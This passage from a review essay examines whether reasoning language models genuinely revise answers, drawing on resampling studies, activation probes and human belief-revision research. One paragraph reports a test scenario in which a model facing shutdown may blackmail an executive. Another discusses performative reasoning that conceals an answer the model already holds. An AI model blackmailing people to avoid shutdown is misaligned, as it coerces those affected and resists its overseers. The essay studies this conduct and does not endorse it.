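Resampling avoids some of these problems because the model itself writes everything after the chosen sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 14-billion-parameter R1-derived model, using one right and one wrong trace for each of ten hard maths problems. At every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement each time. They then set aside replacements that meant much the same as the original. A sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers, which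 they measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had the largest effects. The uncertainty group includes backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." Calculations had smaller effects, but they ranked first when effects were measured with forced answers. We would expect this if a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but the model would nearly always have done that calculation once it had chosen its method.

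One trace shows the difference. The model has to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It starts with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, and gets 20. In sentence 12 it decides to recheck, and in sentence 13 it begins to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. That gives 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The model notices the conflict, goes over its arithmetic, and finally finds that the first 6 should count as 110 in binary, not 0110, because leading zeros don't count.

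Resampling shows that the model's chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show the jump, because at sentence 13 the model had only chosen a better method and still couldn't give the right answer.

This is among the clearest examples of a model changing its mind for a reason, though the order of events is unusual. The model solved the problem again, noted that the two results conflicted, and only then found its error. The leading zero therefore can't be the reason it first arrived at 19, but the conflict could be its reason for giving up 20. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences, so that later text could not draw on them directly. Blocking attention to the decision to recheck particularly affected the sentences noting and explaining the conflict, so these sentences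 were connected to that decision in the model's processing as well as in the wording.

The high importance of backtracking can be reconciled with the finding that late rechecking does nothing. Bogdan and colleagues examined only sentences before the point where the model converged on an answer, after which over 98% of resampled runs agreed. Much of the rechecking that had no effect in the other studies comes after that point. Bogdan and colleagues also chose problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, where a change of direction is most likely to change the result.

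Importance measures how much the answers change, not whether they change for a good reason. A "wait" that led the model to a random new answer would also score highly. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine error correction, but resampling could test it. Researchers could take a sound trace, change 56 to 57 and 44 to 45, cut it after "let me check", and have the model write its own check 100 times. Comparing these runs with continuations of the unaltered trace would show whether a recheck that seems to have no effect would have caught a mistake had there been one.

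### When a deleted sentence comes back

If researchers delete "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56", the model may write the same correction two lines later. The answer would then be the same, so the deleted sentence would seem to have had no effect. The repeated correction acts like the backup process in Frankfurt's example. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) addresses this by resampling repeatedly until an idea stays out of the trace. The number of attempts this takes is the idea's resilience. The paper then measures the idea's effect using only runs in which it never returned.

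Macar and colleagues developed the method on a scenario in which a model reads company emails, learns that it faces shutdown, and may blackmail an executive. Sentences about its survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The survival sentences look like the model's reason for acting, but it would usually have done the same without them. A stated reason for a revision could have just as little effect on the final answer, though Macar and colleagues did not measure the resilience of corrections in arithmetic.

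They also compared two ways of adding doubt to a trace. Handwritten sentences, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", had small and unstable effects on blackmail, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. Experiments that insert a stock phrase may therefore underestimate the effect of a model's own doubts. In maths the contrast was less clear. The model's own sentences had a slightly larger average effect, but the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 32% of them, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones.

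Influences outside the trace can also change how often a model reconsiders. Macar and colleagues gave an R1-derived model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. When they moved the opening sentences of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint, the model became more likely to choose the wrong option, and the effect grew as they moved more sentences. The model seldom backtracked immediately after the moved sentences, so their bias was too slight for it to detect. A trace may therefore lack a "Wait" because something made the model less likely to check its answer, even though the answer was wrong.

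## What a model's activations show when it revises

A model computes every word from its activations, so it can't change its answer from 42 to 44 unless something in those activations has changed. Probes can show roughly when the change happens, and whether it comes before or after the model writes "Wait".

### Answers that a probe can read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through traces from two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At successive points in each trace, they estimated the model's final choice in three ways:

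- A probe predicted it from the activations.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied that it couldn't tell.

A simple probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance on R1's MMLU traces (32%). A probe that learned which earlier tokens to use reached 88%, averaged over the whole trace.

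On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final choice from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up much later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. The evidence that text and activations advance together on hard questions therefore comes mainly from R1. In smaller R1-derived models, which presumably recall fewer facts, the MMLU answers became readable later.

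Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps reasoning without revealing it. A trace can meet this measure without any pretence, because the monitor was instructed to treat a review of the options as neutral and to hold back when in doubt. A student who recognises the right option at once but reads the other three before marking it would show the same gap between becoming confident and revealing the answer.

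An answer that is readable early may also change later. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, forced OLMo-3 to answer at points throughout its traces on four- and six-digit additions. The model could often give the right total before it wrote any reasoning, usually couldn't partway through, and could again near the end. Dalton therefore distinguishes being able to give the right answer at one point from giving it there and at every later point, and finds that this stable commitment comes late.

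### Second thoughts in confident traces

If second thoughts were only for show, we might expect them just as often when a model had been confident all along. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of "inflection point": reconsiderations, which question earlier reasoning; realisations, which bring a new insight; and backtracks, which correct an earlier step. They classed a trace as highly confident if the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 qualified. The table gives the number of inflection points per step.

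| | R1, highly confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The paper's abstract states that inflection points occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". The table supports a weaker claim, that they are about twice as common per step in the less confident traces. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that the highly confident traces, in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, contained about 28% of its steps and 15% of its inflection points. The less confident traces don't all contain a large shift, since they would include one in which the probe's confidence began at 85% and rose smoothly.

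Even the twofold difference doesn't show that the second thoughts were genuine. The less confident traces are probably on harder questions, and a model could have learned to write "wait" more often on those whether or not it had made a mistake. The sorting also keeps any trace in which a check overturned a confident answer out of the highly confident group, because the probe must have given the eventual answer a low probability before the check. The inflection points in the highly confident traces therefore left the answer unchanged, and like other such rechecks, they may be empty or real.

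### Whether the words or the shift come first

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether inflection points were more common in the ten steps after a "probe shift", meaning a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which is consistent with the text reflecting a change that had already happened. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA.

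The results for GPT-OSS are inconsistent. According to the main text, its inflection points tend to come before the shifts, as if writing down a doubt caused the change. But according to the appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, against 35% of stretches without a shift, which suggests that the shift comes first, as with R1. The appendix results for GPQA were the opposite. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the threshold for a shift, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple pattern.

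Even a clear pattern wouldn't have settled whether the change of mind was genuine, because a model can find an error before or after it writes "Wait" and revise for a reason in either case.

The paper examines two of R1's MMLU traces in detail. In one, the question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 has written any reasoning, the probe gives option B more than 90%. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's reading doesn't change. Boppana and colleagues think this is probably performative. The remark about needing to recall the term looks misleading. The three passes are harder to judge, because a real check that confirmed B would also leave the reading unchanged. Researchers could test whether the passes are real checks by inserting a false argument for another option and seeing whether the next pass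 rejects it.

The other question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple of five items. In Python 2 the line prints the first item, and the probe initially favours B, the answer that fits Python 2. Its confidence in B rises to 90% as R1 goes through the options. At step 38, R1 turns to the differences between the two versions of the language, and both the text and the probe move away from B. (In Python 3, `print` needs brackets, so the line is an error.)

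This is much closer to a change of mind. R1 had something like a settled answer, a relevant consideration appeared in the text, and the activations changed at about the same point. The evidence would be stronger if the shift disappeared in a comparison run where the question said "Python 2". We could then conclude that the shift depended on the version and not just on R1 having reached the stage where it usually reconsiders.

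The example also shows the risk of cutting traces short. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and preserved 97% of its accuracy. Stopping at 90% would have left R1 with B on the Python question. *Drop the Act* (2026), a later study that trains models to write less performative text, avoids penalising such corrections. It counts text as performative only if it comes after the point where the model can first give the right answer. In one trace, the model answers 1,200, then remembers to subtract a dragon's reach and gets 200. Only the restatement after that counts as performative.

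Some models reason in their activations instead of in text, and they can switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that in 32% of cases, such models held one leading answer for at least three steps, then switched to another that lasted at least three steps and became the final answer. A habit of writing "wait" can't explain these switches. In 72% of them, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper interprets this as directed error correction. But if the models tend to favor such options early on, they will often switch away from them even without detecting an error.

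### Probes that read whether an answer is right

A shift from B to another option doesn't show that the model registered B as wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to detect directly whether a model registers its answers as right or wrong. They split traces from six reasoning models wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new attempt, and used Gemini to judge the intermediate answer in each piece. The probe predicted Gemini's judgement from the activations at the end of the piece. For an R1-derived Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it scored 0.84 on maths problems and 0.67 on logic problems, where 0.5 is chance. It could also partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished working it out.

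Zhang and colleagues then stopped the same model's maths traces as soon as the probe gave an answer an 85% chance of being right. This saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy hardly changed (88.2% against 88.6%). They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to make good use of this information.

That holds for deciding when to stop. To find out whether models use the information to decide when to change an answer, researchers would compare how often a model drops answers that the probe marks as wrong with how often it drops those marked as right. Even a large difference might reflect the difficulty of the problems, since a probe can score well by detecting hard ones. Yuan and colleagues controlled for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Their probe still distinguished the two in three of four ordinary models, but not in the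 one reasoning model they tested, for which only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

### What happens just before "wait"

Other researchers start from the revision marker and work backwards. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had GPT-4o mark the places where an R1-derived Llama model backtracked. They averaged the activations shortly before those places, most effectively 8 to 13 tokens before, and subtracted the average over all the traces:

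v = mean(h before backtracking) − mean(h overall)

They also ran the same traces through the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning training, and calculated v from its activations. Adding this version of v to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and reasoning training seems to have connected it to backtracking. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

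The direction v is not a reliable sign of backtracking, because it is present through much of a trace and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though adding v had a larger effect. Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering by counting such words, so their results don't show whether the model changed more answers or whether the changes were good ones. In Cariani's terms, they may have found part of the trigger for reconsideration, but not what determines the revision.

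Troitskii and colleagues broke down the same reasoning model's activations just before "wait" into thousands of features and picked out those that most raised or lowered the word's probability. They then strengthened individual features while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" over and over. Several of the features that raise the word's probability only produced strings of "wait wait wait". On 100 maths problems, strengthening any one of four features lengthened traces by 21–45%, but accuracy stayed close to its original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

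There is better evidence that a model's activations can show signs of an error before the model writes a correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. One group of features was active throughout the off-topic text. A second group, linked to words such as "mistake", began to rise as the correction approached and peaked just after it started. We would expect this order if the model detected that it had gone off topic and then responded. But all 146 episodes ended in a correction, and a proper test would also need cases where the model never returned to the subject.

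### Information the model may not use

A probe may pick up a by-product that the model never uses, much as a computer's fan noise shows how hard the machine is working but plays no part in its calculations.

Dalton tested this with the carried digit in addition. When you add 47 and 38, 7 + 8 is 15, so you carry a 1 to the tens. In the fully trained OLMo-3, a probe on the activations at the end of the question correctly classified whether there was a carry about 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then changed the activations along the probe's direction, as if a carry had appeared or disappeared. This didn't move the model towards the corresponding total any more than changes in random directions did. The state the probe read therefore didn't control the answer, though the model may still use the carry in some form spread over several tokens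 or layers.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found information in a model's activations that the model uses. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without written reasoning, judged whether each answer was right, then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. The activations at the line break right after each answer predicted this verdict before the model was asked for it.

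The researchers then scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at two later positions recovered none of it, even though a probe could read the verdict there too.

Blocking a state can also mislead, because a single model can contain a backup process like the one in Frankfurt's problem. When Kumaran and colleagues removed the signal at the line break, error detection hardly changed, because the last token of the answer carried the signal too. Removing both impaired error detection more than removing the answer token's signal alone.

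These results also weaken Yuan and colleagues' conclusion, based on failed attempts to fix errors, that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". In one attempt, they blended activations from a correct trace into a new one, and a small model's accuracy dropped to zero. But activations from a different text could easily disrupt a model whatever the error signal's role. The signal might also cause a revision without supplying a better answer. When Gemma detected a mistake, it changed its answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right.

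A state that a probe can read sometimes has a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's activations, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often rationalised the new choice in its trace. So a model can write a plausible reason for a change that the researchers caused.

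### What would satisfy the route test

The route part of the four-part test covers whether the new answer comes from the correction that the model writes. Researchers could test this more deeply with activations by finding a state that represents the particular error and showing that the model doesn't revise when they block it. If the model wrote "7 × 8 = 54", the state would have to mark 54 as the wrong product, so it should appear there and not after "6 × 9 = 54". Finding "54" in the activations would not be enough, because 54 is in the text.

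With such a state, researchers could run two experiments on the pens trace:

- They could block the state after "42 are left". The model should stop changing its answer to 44, but it should still be able to multiply 7 by 8 when asked and still catch a slip in the subtraction.
- They could replace the state with the one from a trace that says "7 × 8 = 58". The model should then object to 58, although the text says 54.

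Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, come closest to the blocking experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown until it labelled every attempt either "this works" or "not" followed by the wrong total. They then searched its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, for those that attended to the target number. Switching off three of the model's 576 heads almost always stopped it from recognising a correct solution, and it kept trying combinations indefinitely.

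These heads help the model compare a total with the target. They don't identify which step of a calculation went wrong, and most problems don't provide a target. Larger models also have other ways to check. When Lee and colleagues switched off a wider set of heads in a 14-billion-parameter R1-derived model, it usually rejected the correct solution and then recovered for a good reason, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

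*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models detect arithmetic errors in solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models relied heavily on heads that compare the numbers in the text, and altering a few of these heads was enough to control whether the models judged a solution valid. These heads respond to the mismatch between 16 and 13, not to the error in the sum. In the pens trace, 42 follows correctly from 54, so heads of this kind would probably not detect an error.

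The researchers also found that the models check a solution in their middle layers, before the later layers finish computing the answer. When they fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models detected far more errors. Writing a calculation out again might have a similar effect. Once "7 × 8 is 56" is in the trace, the middle layers can compare 56 with the earlier 54 when they process the next token. If so, the second calculation would let the model find the mistake, even when it writes "Wait" out of habit.

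None of these studies found a state that marks one particular step as wrong. Ward's direction, like Phan and colleagues' critique vector, seems to make a model more likely to doubt its work in general. The replacement experiment may also be impossible with current tools. Dalton tried a similar replacement with the carried digit, using a method that learns which part of the activations to swap between two sums. The swap produced the predicted total in at most 12.5% of cases, even though a carry is much simpler than an error and Dalton knew exactly what its value should be.

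## How people change their minds, and how they explain it

When a woman says she has changed her mind about the pens, we usually take her word for it, and nobody first looks for a state in her brain that marks 54 as the wrong product. Psychologists have checked more carefully and found that people respond to reasons only partly and often misdescribe what their reasons were. These findings matter for judging models, because a test that most human changes of mind would fail is too strict.

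### Reversals in mid-movement

The quickest changes of mind that psychologists study happen while a hand is moving. In an experiment that Resulaj, Kiani, Wolpert and Shadlen published in *Nature* in 2009, people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and moved a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people sometimes changed direction partway and moved the handle to the other target.

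*Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) explains how this can happen when there is nothing left to see. The brain takes time to process what the eye receives and to prepare a movement, so when the hand starts moving, the brain has not yet used the last of the evidence. It keeps adding up that evidence, and if the total reaches a level called the change-of-mind bound, the hand changes course. Such reversals are uncommon. In *Movement Improves the Quality of Temporal Perception and Decision-Making*, people reached for a target to show whether an interval had been short or long, and in one group about 3.4% of the movements switched target.

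In the pens trace, no new information arrives between "42 are left" and "Wait". These experiments show that people can also change their minds without new information, because they are still using what they already have. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found reversals even when no further evidence followed the first decision. Most of these reversals came after a slow first response, which suggests a second mechanism.

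These changes depend on more than evidence. Burk and colleagues found that the physical effort involved affects them, and Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, found that they depend on the state of the motor system. Effort can make it sensible to stay with the first target, as it can for Bratman's theatre-goer, but it isn't evidence of which way the dots moved. It would also be a stretch to say that someone whose hand swerves has reopened a settled question. The swerve is more like what Makowski's planners do when they replace part of a plan without reconsidering it.

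### Changed exam answers

Most people believe they shouldn't change their first answer on an exam. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) tested this belief in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*. Coders went through the multiple-choice midterms of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changed answers. In a later article, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The students gained a net total of about 850 right answers, or about one for every two students. None of 33 earlier studies had found that people lowered their scores by changing answers.

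The students were not switching at random. When they switched away from a wrong answer, they chose the right one 69% of the time. If each question had four options, random switching would have done so only a third of the time.

These shares aren't a detection score, because they leave out the answers that nobody changed. If three quarters of the first answers were right, the students would have changed wrong answers at about nine times the rate of right ones. But the students chose which answers to reconsider, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made their models reconsider every answer, so it would be unfair to compare the two. The exam papers also don't show why anyone changed an answer. One student may have noticed a slip, another may have reworked the problem, and a third may have taken a hint from a later question.

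About three in four students think that changing answers lowers their scores. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of the teaching staff thought so too, and only 16% thought it would raise them. Wirtz and colleagues attribute this belief to regret. Changing a right answer to a wrong one is more annoying than failing to fix a wrong one, so people remember it better. In one of their experiments, people took part of a university admissions test and could mark two answers when they were unsure, noting which had come to mind first. They did better when they abandoned their first instinct, but remembered doing worse. People can therefore be good at revising their answers while holding false beliefs about how well they do it.

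### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

When the evidence for a belief turns out to be worthless, people tend to give up only part of the belief. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed this with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then admitted they had assigned these results at random before the test. The students accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better next time, than those told they had done badly. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the admission, made the same mistake about the students' ability, so vanity can't fully explain it.

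*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) extended the result to a belief about the world. Students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half read that the successful one preferred risky choices, and half read that he preferred cautious ones. Some students then learned that the researchers had invented both men. Everyone then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. The table gives the average prediction for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points. Each average comes from ten students.

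| Group | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned it | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the students had given up everything they learned from the invented cases, the gap would have been about zero. It was still 45% of its original size among those who wrote nothing and 84% among those who had explained why risk-takers, or cautious men, make good firefighters. (No group wrote an explanation and kept its evidence, so explaining may also have strengthened the belief beforehand.)

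Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation can support a belief after the original evidence has been discredited. In belief-revision terms, the students started like Bob, whose expectation about Ms Smith's vote depended on what her party did, and ended more like Abe, who held it independently. This needn't be irrational, since thinking about why firefighters take risks might remind someone of real evidence. But students in the two conditions ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong. The students resembled a model that accepts that 54 is wrong but keeps most of its confidence in 42.

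But Ross and colleagues found that the false beliefs generally disappeared when the debriefing also explained how such beliefs persist. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that in most early research, standard debriefings did not completely undo such effects. They describe revised versions, including one that explains how the false feedback worked. Some recent results are much more encouraging. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers persuaded 52% of participants that an invented event had happened. Only 6.8% still believed it straight after the debriefing, and 8% did three days later. *Debriefing works* found that belief in fake news stories had also declined a week after a detailed debriefing, though some people still remembered the events.

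The task in these later studies may have been easier, because learning that researchers invented an event is a good reason to think it never happened. A student who learns that researchers invented two firefighters has to go back to having no evidence about whether real firefighters take risks. The pens trace is more like the invented event, because the right product, 56, both removes the support for 42 and supplies a better answer.

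### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often lack access to the mental processes behind their choices, even when they readily explain those choices. The classic evidence came from comparing groups. If something changes what a group chooses but doesn't appear in the reasons its members give, some of those reasons must be incomplete or wrong, though researchers can't tell whose. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues called the article's legacy mixed, because it was widely cited but no continuing programme of experiments followed it.

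Johansson, Hall and colleagues had already devised a way to test individual people's explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), and counting later reports raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed no more often when the two faces were dissimilar.

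Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which choices were real found the explanations of real and swapped choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others mentioned features of the face they had chosen, so at least some of their original reason remained.

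The low detection rate has held up in similar experiments. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at once, and noticed more when they were certain of their choice. Their preferences shifted towards the swapped faces for some minutes, but not for days or weeks. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, found that supermarket shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas detected no more than a third of the swaps.

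But people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants objected at once to 56.4% of the swaps. After learning about the trick, they identified 115 of the 135 swaps that had passed without comment. Memory of the original choice could explain those later identifications, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the swaps before anyone told them. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported, as pupils do when people are surprised.

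Measuring a person's pupils is rather like probing a model's activations, because both can reveal information that the person or model doesn't use. The participants' own comments are therefore better evidence that they knew. Grassi and colleagues also gave participants five seconds to look before speaking and used no sleight of hand, so the detection rates may not apply to the original card trick. They did find unreported detections in a second experiment that used faces.

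If their criticism is right, people are more aware of their choices, but their explanations are less trustworthy. Ten participants never objected to a swap, and eight of the ten later said that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If those eight had noticed the swap, they were explaining choices they knew they hadn't made. Whether or not they noticed, a fluent and specific reason is weak evidence of why someone made a choice.

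### Models that keep or drop a first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses a method borrowed from research on how people change their minds. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. A second message then presented advice from a fictitious language model and stated that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the rest the letters "xx" replaced it.

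| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The model changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate and when it had been less confident, as a good reasoner should. But it was less likely to change its answer when it could see it, and never did so without opposing advice. This effect vanished when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model (31.3% hidden, 33.2% visible). Kumaran and colleagues compare it to human choice-supportive bias, in which people become more confident in something because they chose it. The hidden condition is a poor example of a change of mind, though, because the model can't reconsider a first answer it can't see.

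Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. If its confidence in its answer is c and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If c is 0.8 and a is 0.7, the result is 0.63, so an ideal reasoner would keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37 and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

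On two-option questions, advice from an adviser who is right half the time carries no information, so the formula returns the original confidence. But when its original answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time after such advice unless its confidence was above about 0.77. Some of those switches would have happened without the advice, because the researchers sampled Gemma's answers at random. The rest look like the behaviour of the unconfident pupil who takes "check that" as a hint that she is wrong.

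One follow-up experiment resembles the card trick. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, it rejected the substitute 74.5% of the time but changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer attributed to it. The comparison with the card trick favors the model, because a number is plainly even or odd, whereas no fact settles which of two faces is more attractive.

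### Nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied models' explanations in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* Eight models answered factual questions while reading a document that gave a false answer. In one condition, the model saw an answer it had given in an earlier run, then the document, presented as a source someone had found. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the false answer in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other.

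Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the written reasoning and compared the rest in pairs, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. Pairs with opposite answers scored 0.784, pairs with the same answer 0.817, and random pairs on different questions 0.140. Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning displays the model's knowledge and stays much the same whichever answer it gives. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Models' ratings of their own confidence were somewhat informative on obscure questions, but they explained only about 2% of the variation in whether the model had prior knowledge of the fact.

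The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the pens problem, where the shop gives away 12 pens, "7 × 8 = 54, and 54 − 12 = 42" and "7 × 8 = 56, and 56 − 12 = 44" would probably also score as nearly identical, even though the corrected product is the only reason the answer changes. In the paper's main example, a document calls Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes him as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and teaches guitar. When it goes along with the document, it adds that there may be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician. When it rejects the document, it says the claim doesn't fit what it knows. Only those short remarks contain the reasons for the opposite answers. The prompts also gave the model different instructions about what to trust, so it could reasonably reach different answers from the same facts.

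Internal reasoning was also available for three of the models, and it differed more between opposite answers than their explanations to the user did (0.709 against 0.787). Most of that gap came from Gemini. If the gap holds up, explanations written for users may obscure some of what changed, and reasoning traces would be better evidence of it than the answers that follow them.

Kumaran and colleagues compared answers before and after a message, and Jeripity Venkata compared separate runs under different prompts, so neither study examined a change within a single trace. A model that gives opposite answers in two runs hasn't changed its mind in either of them. The studies bear on the pens trace only indirectly, by showing how models treat an answer presented as their own and how poorly an explanation can match a decision.

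### How far human failings excuse the models

The human results support a lenient standard for what counts as a genuine change of mind. When students changed an answer, they went from right to wrong a quarter of the time, and they kept around half of a belief, or more, after the evidence for it was gone. People also explained choices they hadn't made. If a genuine change of mind required full sensitivity to reasons, or an accurate account of them afterwards, people would seldom change their minds. A model could therefore miss many errors, or give the wrong explanation for a correction, and still have revised its answer much as people do.

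But this argument only lowers the standard for a genuine change of mind. It doesn't show that any model meets it. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to change each exam answer would fail the same tests without reconsidering anything. People fail them too, but other evidence shows that they can reconsider. A better debriefing removes most of the false belief, people who change exam answers move to the right answer twice as often as away from it, and many people who say nothing about a swapped photograph have noticed it.

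Models show signs of something similar. In Tsui's experiment, adding "Wait" brought out an ability that the models weren't using, much as the fuller debriefing did for the students. But neither that experiment nor the planted-error experiments showed that models respond to the particular mistake.

None of these human experiments measured whether people who corrected an answer had found the slip that caused the error. The exam study recorded only which answers changed. Researchers could measure this with the method used to study choice blindness. People would type out their working for a set of arithmetic problems, and the software would quietly change a 56 to 54 in some of them and to 58 in others. Researchers could then count how many people corrected the total and how many identified the wrong product.
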